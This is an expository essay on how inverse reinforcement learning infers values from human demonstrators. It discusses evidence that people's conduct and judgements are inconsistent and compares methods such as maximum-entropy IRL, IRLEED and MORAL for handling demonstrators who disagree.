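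In earlier work, Schwitzgebel and Rust found that philosophers mostly rated the ethicists in their departments no better behaved than colleagues who specialised in metaphysics or the theory of knowledge. Ethics books also seemed to go missing from university libraries more often than other philosophy books, though environmental ethicists did leave less litter at conferences. In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust write that they have generally found no average difference between the conduct of ethicists and that of other professors.

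Moral reflection may still affect behaviour despite these findings. It may help some people and give others better excuses, so that the effects cancel out, or ethicists might behave worse than average without it. Schwitzgebel and Rust leave both possibilities open. These possibilities matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to study ethics, but less to a designer choosing demonstrators, who needs to know how ethicists behave rather than how they would have behaved in another profession.

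The survey may also make the gap look wider than it is, because it asked whether actions were morally good or bad, not whether they were obligatory. Someone can think it good to give 10% of their income and give only 3% without violating their principles. The question about meat didn't distinguish factory farming from humane farming, so a professor who objected mainly to factory farms might have called meat-eating bad and then eaten pork from a farm they approved of. Schwitzgebel and Rust knew about this problem but kept the questions simple because they saw no way to respect everyone's distinctions without adding confusing ones.

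### The same choice in different words

If conduct is a poor guide to an ethicist's values, a designer might prefer to learn from the ethicist's considered judgements. This works only if those judgements are fairly stable. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) tested whether the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their judgements. The order affected their judgements about as much as it affected other people's. It even affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

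The philosophers may have answered too quickly, or the dilemmas may have been outside their specialty. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to create the conditions in which expertise was most likely to help. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of each group to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

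Some of the questions were versions of the trolley problem. In one case, someone can save five people from a runaway boxcar by switching it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker into its path. Of the people who read the switch case first, 24% rated the two actions as equally good or bad, compared with 45% of those who read the same two cases in the opposite order.

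Other questions used a well-known problem from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease is expected to kill 800 people. One programme will certainly save 200 of them. The other has a one-in-four chance of saving everybody and otherwise saves nobody. Some people read how many would be saved under each programme, and others read the equivalent numbers of deaths. Across this problem and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of the philosophers preferred the gamble when they read about people being saved, and 79% when they read about people dying.

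Because each philosopher saw a randomly chosen wording, we can estimate how much of their disagreement reflected a lasting difference of opinion. If we assume that nobody reacted in the opposite direction, choosing the gamble only when the question was about saving people, then 32% would gamble under either wording, 21% would play safe under either, and 47% would change their choice with the wording. On this assumption, nearly half of the philosophers had no settled answer, and the rest had settled answers but disagreed with one another.

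An IRL system could easily infer the wrong values from these answers. If it modelled the philosophers as a single Boltzmann-rational chooser with a rationality parameter of 1, it would infer from the answers about dying that the gamble is better by 1.3, and from the answers about saving that it is worse by 0.75. If it were given only one of the two wordings, nothing in its data would show that the wording had affected the answers.

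Neither expertise nor reflection made the effects detectably smaller. The philosophers in the reflection group took about twice as long over the trolley cases, but the order of the cases affected them as much as before. It had at least as much effect on professors who specialised in ethics, people who claimed expertise in these very problems, and people who said they had held a stable opinion beforehand. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say they were surprised. They still suspect that some philosophers are expert enough to resist such effects, but they have not found evidence of it.

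People's answers to the disease problem may be more reasonable than they seem. Someone might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "600 people will die" to mean at least 600. It would then be sensible to prefer the safe programme under the first wording and the gamble under the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that if people read the problems this way, their answers to a second problem with the opposite wording should have matched those of people who saw that wording first. Instead, those answers moved closer to an even split. Experts on framing would also be the least likely to misread the question.

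Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, found some signs that training helps. They gave moral philosophers and laypeople five moral scenarios, each adapted to trigger a different known bias. In one, a man on a pier can make a noise that will draw a shark away from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Laypeople were more willing to approve of making the noise when the question mentioned the swimmers being saved than when it mentioned the fisherman being killed. The wording had no significant effect on the moral philosophers. In the scenario based on the disease problem, however, the wording affected both groups.

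The evidence for this protection is less secure than it sounds. Across all five scenarios, the effect was somewhat larger for laypeople, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. In reply to Schwitzgebel, Wiegmann also acknowledged that the laypeople's result in the shark case would not remain significant after correcting for the number of effects tested, though he would still bet on it holding up. Even if it does, Horvath and Wiegmann note that nobody could have predicted without experiments which biases philosophers would escape.

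These results are a problem for anyone who hopes to avoid the difficulties of learning from behaviour by asking people what they would endorse on reflection. If a person's reflective answer depends on which case they read first, there may be no single answer for the designer to find. But these cases are puzzles in which the considerations are close to balanced or hard to compare. A philosopher's view on whether it is wrong to run over a child for fun presumably doesn't depend on the order of the questions. A designer could therefore ask the same question in several ways and put more trust in the answers that don't change.

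### Skilled people at work

Most of the experts engineers record are skilled at a task but have no special training in ethics. Researchers can test fairly directly whether drivers act on their values, because a car can show them other ways of driving. In 2017, Basu and colleagues used a driving simulator to study whether people want an automated car to drive as they do. Most preferred a more defensive style than their own, and they also tended to prefer the style they *thought* was their own.

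This result is a problem for a carmaker that plans to learn from customers' driving, because a system that matched each customer perfectly would drive more aggressively than many of them want. But it doesn't show that these people drive against their values. A passenger can't brake, so it is reasonable to want more room from the car in front when someone else is in control. Someone might endorse a one-second gap when they drive and a two-second gap when a machine does. Their mistaken belief about their own style is better evidence of a real failing, since it suggests that they wouldn't recognise their own driving if they saw it from outside.

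Professional experience does not reliably stop people from being influenced by how a problem is worded. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study by Reyna and colleagues in which intelligence analysts were more susceptible than college students to the wording of the disease problem, and a review of many experiments that found no significant difference between types of participant. In courts, where decisions have real consequences, judges who receive identical case files may recommend quite different sentences.

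Judges' sentences can differ because the judges hold different values or because they are inconsistent, and one set of decisions per judge won't separate the two causes. Suppose one judge gives a burglar two years and, months later, having forgotten the file, gives four years for the same burglary. A colleague gives six years both times. The three-year difference between their averages looks like a disagreement about how severely to punish burglary. The two-year difference between the first judge's own sentences looks like inconsistency, unless something relevant changed in the meantime. If the court keeps only one decision for each file, its data won't show that second difference, and an IRL system trained on the data might treat all the variation in sentences as error, or attribute all of it to the judges' values.

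### Acting against your values without noticing

In bounded ethicality, people don't notice that their actions conflict with their values, unlike the smoker who wants to quit and knows that each cigarette goes against that wish. Kim and colleagues describe several forms of it. One is ordinary prejudice. A manager who sincerely believes in treating applicants equally may rate the same CV lower when it has a woman's name on it, because of associations the manager is unaware of. Another is motivated blindness, where people fail to notice wrongdoing because noticing it would be against their interests. For example, an auditor whose firm depends on a client's fees might honestly see nothing odd in that client's accounts.

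An IRL system that learned from the manager's decisions would infer a preference for men. This would describe the decisions accurately, but the manager would reject it. As with the smoker, more data would not help.

Bounded ethicality is in one respect harder to deal with than weak will. The smoker can tell an observer about the conflict, but the manager isn't aware of one. Nobody, including the manager, can see the pattern until someone compares a few hundred of the decisions.

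Kim and colleagues cite research suggesting that people often avoid unethical behaviour when they switch from quick, intuitive thinking to slow, analytical thinking. This can be reconciled with the finding that the philosophers who took twice as long were just as susceptible to order and wording, since the research Kim and colleagues cite is about conduct rather than judgements about puzzles. It may also be easier to correct a bias when you can check the result, as a manager can by covering up the names. But a designer shouldn't assume that slowing the experts down will be enough.

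### What a gap between word and deed can mean

Suppose a professor says that she answers every email from a student, and then doesn't answer one. At least three things might have happened.

An expert might believe that she should answer a message and mean to do so, but give in to tiredness at the end of the day. An observer who learned only from her inbox would then get her values wrong, because her conduct does not reflect them.

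She might also have said it to look good, in which case her inbox is the better evidence and believing her would mislead the observer. Schwitzgebel and Rust found plenty of reason to suspect that some respondents did this. About four in ten of the philosophers missing from the American Philosophical Association's membership list claimed to be members. Only 2% to 4% of each group admitted to any dishonest answers. The philosophers who gave the most suspicious answers condemned dishonesty in surveys more strongly than the others did.

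Alternatively, the survey question may have been ambiguous. Among the professors who claimed to answer all student emails, received all three test messages and had a confirmed email address, only 31% answered all three. But some respondents later explained that they had taken "student" to mean a student whose name they recognised, and the students in the test were fictional. A professor who ignored an unfamiliar name could therefore have answered the survey truthfully and acted on her values.

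Her conduct gives a false picture of what she values only in the first case, as does that of the manager with the unnoticed prejudice. A survey that finds a gap between what experts say and what they do is therefore not enough to show that their behaviour is a bad guide to their values. Some of the ethicists who condemned meat and ate it were probably weak-willed, some may have exaggerated their disapproval, and some may have been thinking of farms that treat animals better. We can't tell from the survey how many belong in each group.

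### Should an observer trust what people do over what they say?

Many economists would tell the observer to ignore the survey. Under the theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, we infer what people prefer from what they choose when they have alternatives. Choosing one option means giving up the others, while stating a preference requires no such sacrifice. On this view, an ethicist who condemns eating pork and then orders it has shown that she prefers eating it to living by her principle.

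The email results support this distrust of what people say. Professors' estimates of how often they answered students' emails accounted for only about 2% of the variation in how often they answered the test messages. A designer who wanted to predict whether a professor would reply next week would do much better to look at her record than to ask her.

But predicting what people will do is a different task from finding out what they value, and Amartya Sen spent much of his career arguing that economists had conflated the two. In one of his examples, a dinner guest would like an apple. If only one is left in the bowl, she leaves it for somebody else out of politeness, but if there are two, she takes one. If we looked only at her choices, we would conclude that she prefers no apple to an apple in the first case and the reverse in the second. No fixed ranking of those two outcomes fits both choices,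 even though the guest is not being irrational.

A defender of revealed preference can correctly reply that the observer described the options badly. Taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two, and her choices are consistent once we distinguish them. An IRL engineer would make the same correction by adding a feature that records whether anyone else goes without. But the engineer would have to know that this matters to the guest. Many other properties of the bowl also changed between the two cases, such as its weight, and we pick out the right one because we already know something about manners.

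Sen also thought that people sometimes act out of commitment, choosing what they believe is right even though another option would be better for them. If a professor goes out in the rain to vote, her choice shows that, all things considered, she would rather vote than stay in. It doesn't show whether she enjoys voting, fears what her neighbours will think, or dislikes it but thinks she ought to. A household robot that took her trip as evidence of what she enjoys might plan similar outings for her even if she disliked this one.

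Sen accepted that people's words can mislead, but he complained that economists exaggerated how hard it is to learn from what people say and underestimated how hard it is to learn from what they do. This seems right about the professors, whose words and behaviour were misleading in different ways.

An observer doesn't always have to choose between what people say and what they do, because people also act to change their own habits. A smoker who pays for a course to help them quit has backed up their words with money. If someone condemns eating meat but eats it on Fridays, signing up for vegetarian meal deliveries is better evidence of their values than either the condemnation or the Friday dinners. Such choices require people to give something up, as economists ask of this kind of evidence, and they concern the conduct that the observer is trying to interpret. A designer can also create opportunities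 for them. For example, a carmaker could show the driver a recording of the people left standing at the kerb, and offer a setting that makes the car stop for everyone. If the driver turns it on and leaves it on for a month, even on mornings when they are running late, the carmaker has good reason to think that "always stop" was sincere. If the driver watches the recording and leaves the setting off, the earlier 60% looks more like a fair measure of how much they care.

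## What is learned when demonstrators disagree

Even if a carmaker could correctly infer each driver's values from that driver's behaviour, it would find that drivers differ, while most IRL methods fit a single reward function. The simplest response is pooling: fitting one reward function or policy to everybody's recordings as if one person had produced them. The car's resulting behaviour depends on which features the engineer chose and how the car uses the reward, and it may be something that no driver in the data would do.

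### Half to the left and half to the right

A lorry has broken down in the middle of a wide road. Half the drivers pass it on the left and half on the right, and nobody hits it. The engineer records one feature, each car's sideways position $x$, which is −1 on the left, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right.

A common way to fit a reward is maximum-entropy IRL. As Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, explain, it picks the policy that matches the demonstrators' average features and shows no preferences beyond that. With one weight $\theta$ on sideways position, the learner's policy is

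$$P(x)=\frac{e^{\theta x}}{e^{-\theta}+1+e^{\theta}}.$$

The drivers' average position is 0, and the learner's average is 0 only if $\theta=0$. All three positions are then equally likely, so the car drives into the lorry a third of the time. (A program that copied the drivers by averaging their steering would hit it every time.)

Neither more recordings nor a less even split would help. If 60% of the drivers went left, the average would be −0.2, $\theta$ would be about −0.3, and the car would still hit the lorry 32% of the time. The usual guarantee for feature matching still holds, in that the learner does exactly as well as the drivers under any reward that is a multiple of $x$. But no such reward makes both sides better than the middle.

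The engineer can fix this by adding the distance from the centre, $|x|$, as a second feature. The drivers' average distance is 1, which the learner can match only by avoiding the middle. If the weight on distance is 5, the car hits the lorry 0.3% of the time, and this rate approaches zero as the weight grows. The car now passes on the left and right equally often, as the drivers did.

Here the engineer can tell from the crash that a feature is missing. In other tasks the failure could be much harder to spot. Suppose half the nurses on a ward tell dying patients everything, and half say nothing about the prognosis, because each nurse has found out what the patient wants to know. If frankness is the only feature, a robot that matches the nurses' average frankness will tell a third of its patients vague half-truths, which none of the nurses did.

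### Seventy who yield and thirty who don't

The drivers at the lorry all wanted the same thing. Now suppose that, of 100 drivers at a crossing, 70 always yield to pedestrians and 30 never do. With one feature, whether the car yields, the pooled reward for yielding is

$$\theta=\ln\frac{70}{30}\approx 0.85.$$

A car that follows the maximum-entropy policy will yield 70% of the time, while one that uses the same reward but always takes the best-scoring action will yield every time. The choice between them determines how much influence the minority has, though the engineer may see it as a technical detail. The 30 drivers in the minority have no influence on the car that always takes the best-scoring action, and even 49 out of 100 would have none. The maximum-entropy car gives them influence in proportion to their numbers, as if it picked one of the 100 drivers at random at each crossing and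 did what that driver would do. Social choice theorists call this rule random dictatorship.

Proportional influence serves pedestrians badly here, though it sounds fairer, because they cannot predict whether the car will stop. The maximising car is safer only because most of the drivers yield. If 70 drivers never yielded and 30 always did, the maximising car would never yield, and pedestrians might prefer the proportional car, which would stop 30% of the time.

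The pooled reward also doesn't distinguish between kinds of disagreement. A hundred drivers who each yield 70% of the time, through inattention, would produce the same $\theta$. The carmaker needs to record who was driving to tell the two populations apart. A driver who yields 70% of the time has a 3% chance of yielding at ten crossings in a row, so ten labelled recordings per driver would show whether the drivers form two camps or are all inattentive.

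### Disagreement as noise

Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, assume that demonstrators disagree less than they seem to. In their model, there is one underlying set of weights $w^*$, and each teacher $i$ acts perfectly on a slightly different set,

$$w_i=w^*+\eta_i,$$

where $\eta_i$ is random noise, independent from one teacher to the next. The aim is to find a policy that does well under $w^*$.

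Noothigattu and colleagues defend the assumption with a comparison that the philosopher John Rawls drew between morality and grammar. According to the linguist Noam Chomsky, competent speakers know the principles of their language but make mistakes because of distraction, shifts of attention and limited memory. Rawls suggested that people similarly share moral principles that their conduct only approximates. Noothigattu and colleagues add that work in moral psychology has supported this theory.

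The comparison fits a driver who fails to yield because a child is shouting in the back seat. But languages also have dialects. Someone who grew up saying "I might could come" is following a rule of their dialect, and an observer who treated the phrase as a slip would be wrong about both the speaker and the grammar. The 30 drivers who never yield are at least as consistent as the 70 who do, which we would not expect if they were trying to follow the same rule and failing.

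If the assumption is correct, a learner that matches the average features of the pooled demonstrations does about as well as the average teacher. Noothigattu and colleagues compare the learner with a "uniform mixture", a policy that picks one teacher at random and acts as that teacher would throughout. They prove that, given enough teachers and long enough recordings, any method that matches average features earns almost the same reward under $w^*$ as this mixture. The result covers both maximum-entropy IRL and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

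A short argument shows how much worse than the best policy that can be. Let $\mu_i$ be teacher $i$'s feature totals and $\mu^*$ those of the best policy under $w^*$. The teacher's own policy is best under the teacher's own weights, so $(w^*+\eta_i)\cdot\mu_i\ge(w^*+\eta_i)\cdot\mu^*$. Rearranging gives

$$w^*\cdot(\mu^*-\mu_i)\;\le\;\eta_i\cdot(\mu_i-\mu^*)\;\le\;\|\eta_i\|\,\|\mu_i-\mu^*\|.$$

The left-hand side is the reward the teacher loses by acting on noisy weights. With $d$ features, each on a fixed scale and with noise of a fixed size, both lengths on the right can grow with the square root of $d$, so the loss can grow in proportion to $d$. Noothigattu and colleagues prove a bound of this form for the average teacher and give an example in which the loss grows that fast. They expect pooling to do much better in practice, and their experiments support this. But adding features, which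 helped in the example of the car and the lorry, also gives teachers more ways to differ. Recording more teachers does not eliminate the loss, because averaging many slightly wrong policies still gives a slightly wrong result.

### When the best action is the rarest

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that sometimes no method can work out $w^*$ and beat the average teacher, even with unlimited data. They had been trying to prove that this was possible.

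Their construction has a single situation with three possible actions and, to begin with, two features. To make it concrete, let the features be the passengers' comfort and the pedestrians' ease:

| Action | Comfort | Ease |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Drive on | 1 | $-\delta/2$ |
| Stop dead | $-\delta/2$ | 1 |

Here $\delta$ is a positive number. If the true weights are both $v$, slowing down is worth $v$ and the other two actions are worth $v(1-\delta/2)$, so slowing down is best. But a teacher whose noisy weights favour comfort will drive on, and one whose weights favour ease will stop. Only teachers whose weights are nearly equal will slow down. Noothigattu and colleagues choose $\delta$ so that exactly a third of the teachers choose each action.

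They then add two more features with the roles rotated, so that a different action is the balanced one. In one world, only the original two features have any weight, and slowing down is best. In another, only the new two do, and driving on is best. In both worlds, a third of the teachers take each action, so even an observer who knew the exact proportions among infinitely many teachers could not tell which world they came from. In the worst case, therefore, no method can do better than imitating a random teacher.

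A method can do better in easier cases, such as problems with only one situation. For these, Noothigattu and colleagues search for the weights that would produce the observed share of teachers choosing each action, assuming normally distributed noise. The method needs at least $m-1$ features for $m$ actions. They tested it on a doubled version of the first table, with 500 simulated teachers, true weights of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. If $\delta$ is 0.1, only about 5.5% of such teachers slow down, and the rest divide equally between driving on and stopping dead. Picking the most popular action fails whenever $\delta$ is well below 1, but the new method found the best action in every run unless $\delta$ was extremely close to zero.

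So the right policy may be one that hardly anybody demonstrates. When $\delta$ is 0.1, slowing down would beat either alternative in a head-to-head vote, by about 53% to 47%, because it is nearly everyone's second choice. People's actions don't reveal their second choices, so the method infers them by assuming that the teachers are scattered around a common centre.

If that centre is bad, the method will find it just as reliably. Noothigattu and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that learning from people whose values are not centred on a reasonable moral system may lead to undesirable behaviour, and that designers must think about whom they choose as teachers.

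### Sorting people by what they want

If the disagreement isn't noise, the observer can look for groups in the demonstrations. Noothigattu and colleagues describe earlier work by Babeş-Vroman and colleagues (2011) and by Choi and Kim (2012), in which the demonstrations come from several intentions, each with its own reward function. The program has to sort the demonstrations into groups and treat each group as the product of one policy. It can start by guessing several reward functions, then assign each demonstration to the one that explains it best, refit the reward functions, and repeat until the groups stop changing.

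Clustering solves the lorry problem without a new feature. The drivers who pass on the left have an average position of −1, and those who pass on the right have an average of 1. A learner can match an average of −1 only by always going left. A car that stuck to either cluster would never hit the lorry. At the crossing, clustering would separate the 70 who yield from the 30 who don't.

The engineer would then know that there are two policies, but not which one the car should follow or why the groups behave differently. The 30 might be selfish, or they might all drive ambulances, or they might have learned to drive in a place where pedestrians always wait. And because this approach assumes nothing about how the groups' rewards relate to each other, it has no guarantees comparable to those that Noothigattu and colleagues get from the like-minded assumption.

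### Estimating each person's skill

Beliaev and Pedarsani keep the idea of one true reward but let demonstrators depart from it in two ways. In their method, IRLEED, demonstrator $i$ acts on the reward

$$r_i(s,a)=(\theta+\epsilon_i)\cdot f(s,a)$$

with rationality parameter $\beta_i$. Here $f$ stands for the features and $\theta$ for the true weights. The bias $\epsilon_i$ describes how far the person's idea of the reward is off, and $\beta_i$ describes how reliably they act on it. Nobody tells the program who is skilled. It estimates all of these quantities together, by looking for the values that make the recordings most probable. As it does so, the demonstrators with a higher $\beta_i$ have more influence on $\theta$.

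Like Noothigattu and colleagues, Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that ordinary pooled IRL does only as well as the average demonstrator. Their own method, IRLEED, often does better. In small grid worlds with five flawed demonstrators, it earned 30% more than maximum-entropy IRL on average. In the Lunar Lander game, when the simulated pilots were both erratic and biased, the average pilot reached 46% of the best pilot's score. A standard method that ignored differences in skill reached 68%, and IRLEED reached 128%. When all the pilots were good, the two methods did equally well.

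There is less evidence from real people. For two Atari games, Beliaev and Pedarsani combined a simulated expert's play with recordings of skilled human players. In Space Invaders, IRLEED scored 910 when trained on the mixture and 768 when trained on the expert's play alone, so the human recordings helped. But the recordings came from screenshots whose colours and timing did not match the game, so no method learned to play well from them alone, and much of the apparent human error in this test was a recording fault.

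IRLEED is not guaranteed to find the true reward, because adding any amount to $\theta$ and subtracting it from every $\epsilon_i$ leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. It could even set $\theta$ to zero and attribute each person's behaviour entirely to their own bias. Beliaev and Pedarsani therefore penalise large biases, which amounts to assuming that demonstrators mostly want the same thing.

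### Is the dissenter incompetent?

A method that measures skill by agreement with a shared reward may rate people as unskilled when they want something else. None of these papers tests this, but the model is simple enough that we can work out what would happen at the crossing.

Suppose 70 drivers yield 90% of the time and 30 yield 10% of the time, which keeps the numbers finite. First consider the version without biases, where people differ only in $\beta_i$. (Beliaev and Pedarsani point out that an earlier method, ILEED, makes this assumption.) With $\theta$ set to 1, a $\beta$ of 2.2 reproduces the majority's behaviour exactly. The minority's behaviour would require a $\beta$ of −2.2, but the model does not allow negative values, so the best fit is $\beta=0$, which describes them as tossing a coin at every crossing. Since each person's influence on $\theta$ is proportional to their $\beta$,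 the 30 drivers have no influence. Making $\theta$ negative and treating the majority as coin-tossers would fit the data less well, because there are more of them.

So the worry is fully justified in this version. Thirty people with a firm and consistent practice appear to have none, only because they are outnumbered.

Adding the biases improves the description. The program can now say that the minority act reliably on a reward of −2.2. If we hold every $\beta$ at 1 and choose the smallest biases that fit (measured by their squares), the shared reward is the average of the individual ones:

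$$0.7(2.2)+0.3(-2.2)\approx 0.88.$$

The minority's bias is about −3.1 and the majority's is 1.3. The minority has some influence on the shared reward this time, but in the model it is still more than twice as inaccurate as the majority. Without the penalty, a shared reward of −2.2, which makes the minority perfectly accurate, would fit the recordings equally well. The ranking of the two groups therefore comes from the penalty and their relative size, and the behaviour gives no evidence that the 30 are worse judges of when to yield.

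Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) use a better definition in *The Expertise Problem*, which studies people who teach a machine by comparing pairs of behaviours rather than by demonstrating. They define expertise as the ability to assess behaviour reliably by one's *own* underlying preferences, and they let it vary from question to question, so someone may be a good judge of braking and a poor judge of parking. By this definition, a driver who knowingly and consistently refuses to yield may be an expert. However, their model gives all the teachers the same true reward, which brings the problem back.

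Ignoring skill altogether also makes learning worse. In Daniels-Koch and Freedman's experiments with four simulated teachers, a program learning to make a figure walk scored 259 when it picked teachers at random and 890 when it always asked the one who knew most about the question. In the second case, the program was told how much each teacher knew, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge would not be possible with real people.

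A designer can reduce the risk of mistaking different values for poor skill by measuring skill with something other than agreement. If the 30 drivers also misjudge gaps and brake late when they are trying to stop, they are probably poor drivers. If they handle the car as well as anyone, their low score for yielding is more likely to reflect what they want. The designer can also check whether people who supposedly act at random really do. Someone who decided by tossing a coin would yield about 25 times in 50 crossings, and the chance of yielding five times or fewer is about 2 in a billion. A driver with that record is almost certainly not choosing at random, so someone should ask for an explanation before the program discards the data.

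### Learning from people who are known to be worse

Disagreement can be an advantage when the designer does have outside knowledge of skill. *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a racing team that can record professionals, test drivers and newcomers. The paper assumes that one demonstrator is optimal and that the observer knows an upper limit on how much worse each of the others is.

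The driver who accepted a 10-second delay but refused a 30-second detour shows how this works. Those choices put the weight on an injury somewhere between 10,000 and 30,000 seconds. Suppose a trainee doesn't slow down at the first crossing, and the instructor knows that the trainee's choices there never cost more than the equivalent of 5 seconds. Slowing down is better by $w/1000-10$ seconds, so

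$$\frac{w}{1000}-10\le 5,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad w\le 15{,}000.$$

The trainee's mistake cut the range from 20,000 seconds to 5,000. If the trainee had slowed down as the expert did, the observer would have learned nothing new. Poiani and colleagues prove that, in general, weaker demonstrators narrow the set of possible rewards only where they do something the expert doesn't, and only if the limit on their error is tight enough.

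Such limits can come from knowing why someone is worse. For example, if a demonstrator wants the same thing as the expert but discounts the future at 0.91 per step instead of 0.90, the loss is at most 2.2 by Poiani and colleagues' formula, when the most anyone could earn is 10. Adding weaker demonstrators narrows the set of possible rewards, but estimating the narrower set takes at least as much data as estimating the original one, and can take far more if those demonstrators do some things only rarely.

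Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do not assume that any demonstrator is optimal. For each demonstrator, they find all the rewards under which that person's behaviour is within a declared distance of the best possible, then keep only the rewards that meet this test for every demonstrator. They prove that this can recover the right rewards even if nobody is close to optimal, provided that the demonstrators together cover enough of the task.

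Their test used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that offered short cuts. In one version, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth knew them all. In the other, each demonstrator knew a single portal, and a different one each time. The figures show how far the truly best behaviour falls short under the reward that each method inferred, so lower is better:

| | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
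|---|---|---|
| Increasing knowledge, new method | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing knowledge, maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each, new method | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each, maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

When each demonstrator knew only one portal, maximum-entropy IRL hardly improved, because most demonstrators ignored any given portal and the method treated the majority's behaviour as good. The new method could combine 20 pieces of partial knowledge. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues found a similar but smaller advantage when a language model learned to use five arithmetic tools from demonstrators who each understood only one. With all five demonstrators, the new method's inferred scores were higher for the fully correct answer than for a nearly correct one 75% of the time, while maximum entropy averaged 32%.

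These demonstrators differed in what they knew but shared a single goal. The method does something odd when people's goals conflict. Suppose the designer declares that everyone at the crossing is within 0.1 of the best. Because some drivers always yield, the method rules out any reward on which driving on is better by more than 0.1. Because others never yield, it also rules out any on which yielding is better by more than 0.1. On the rewards that remain, it hardly matters what the car does, although both groups may think it matters a great deal. Of these, the method picks one on which the average demonstrator outscores a poor baseline by as much as possible. If the baseline is a coin toss, that reward favours yielding by 0.1, because the demonstrators yield 70% of the time and the coin toss only 50%. A car that maximised this reward would always yield.

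Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues concede that the declared limits may be unknown, and suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking the results. This is reasonable for short cuts, because anyone can check whether the traveller arrived sooner. But at the crossing, declaring how far the 30 are from the best behaviour would require deciding who is right.

### Keeping the rewards apart

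The other way to deal with conflicting goals is to keep them separate until someone has said how to combine them. *MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) learns a separate reward function from each expert's demonstrations. The machine then maximises a weighted sum of these rewards. To set the weights, it repeatedly shows a person two examples of its own behaviour, asks which is better and updates its estimate. It chooses the pairs for which the answer should be most informative.

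This allows compromises at the crossing that pooling yes-or-no decisions would not. Suppose one group of drivers treats an injury as equal to 30,000 seconds of delay and the other treats it as equal to 5,000. If each reward gets half the weight, the car treats an injury as equal to 17,500 seconds, so it will accept a delay of up to 17.5 seconds to remove a 1-in-1,000 risk of injury. Someone who thinks this is too cautious or too reckless can change the weights, and everyone can see the two original positions.

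Peschl and colleagues tested the method in a simulated town where an agent delivered parcels and could also help people, clean up dirt and avoid breaking vases. One expert helped people and the other cleaned, while both avoided the vases. With 25 answers about which behaviour was better, the agent learned to divide its effort among delivering, helping and cleaning in proportions close to those requested, for a wide range of requests.

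They then tried to corrupt the agent, using only the two experts' rewards and answering every question in favour of whichever behaviour broke more vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on. This happened because the weights can't be negative, so if both experts' rewards penalise breaking a vase, every weighted sum does too. *MORAL* acknowledges that this protection holds only if all the rewards in the mixture lead to safe behaviour. When the mixture included the engineers' own reward for deliveries, which took no account of vases, giving that reward more weight led to more broken vases.

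For the same reason, changing how much weight each expert gets cannot remove an injustice they all practise. If the experts had all been Montgomery bus drivers who enforced segregated seating, the machine would have learned to enforce it too, whatever the weights.

Before combining the rewards, *MORAL* divides each one by the total that the corresponding expert's own policy earns. This implicitly gives each expert's way of doing things equal weight, however much or little the expert cares. The person who answers the questions can correct for this if they know how much each expert cares. That person has a great deal of power, because *MORAL* keeps the experts' disagreement visible but relies on one individual to settle it. In effect, choosing whose demonstrations to learn from is replaced by choosing who answers the questions.

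All the experts and judges in these experiments were programs. When one answer in ten was random, the match with the requested proportions got much worse, and real people would probably be less consistent than that. Learning a separate reward for every person may also be impractical with large datasets. Peschl and colleagues suggest learning one for each pattern of behaviour instead, which would combine their method with clustering.

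### When variety helps

Demonstrators who share an aim but face different circumstances can reveal more than any one of them could. Suppose two people have the same values, but the first multiplies the value of a reward that comes a step later by 0.9 and the second by 0.8. If the first waits for the later reward and the second takes the earlier one, the later reward must be worth between 1.11 and 1.25 times the earlier one before discounting. The first person's choice alone would give only the lower limit.

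Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when differences between experts are enough to identify the reward they share. If a single expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, their behaviour determines the reward only up to one free number per state. Adding a second expert with the same reward but a different environment or discount rate can remove all of this freedom except for a constant added everywhere, which never affects behaviour. This happens if and only if a matrix built from the two environments and discount rates has rank $2|S|-1$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. The matrix doesn't depend on the experts' behaviour, so an engineer who knows the environments and discount rates can check the condition before recording any demonstrations.

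A mixture of careful and careless people can also help. *Human irrationality* made a similar point about single demonstrators, and *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, a less rational teacher gives more informative answers. It also proves that answers to random questions will eventually reveal the true weights if every teacher chooses better options more often than worse ones.

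Both results require the demonstrators to have the same reward. If the patient and impatient people in the example wanted different things, the range from 1.11 to 1.25 could be wrong for both of them, and nothing in their two choices would show it. The carmaker can make such mistakes less likely by recording the same people in several situations. If a driver from a quiet village and one from a busy city each drive like the other when on the other's streets, their earlier differences were probably due to the streets.

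Rolland and colleagues prove that, however many experts are observed, their behaviour can't fully identify the reward if part of the world changes independently of everything else, including what people do. If traffic lights run on a timer, for example, drivers' behaviour won't show how much they care about the colour of the lights for its own sake. This doesn't matter for a self-driving car that can't change the lights either, but it would matter for a machine with more control than the people it learned from. A machine that took over the lights would have to learn what drivers prefer in some other way.

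## Whose demonstrations developers have used, and what difference it made

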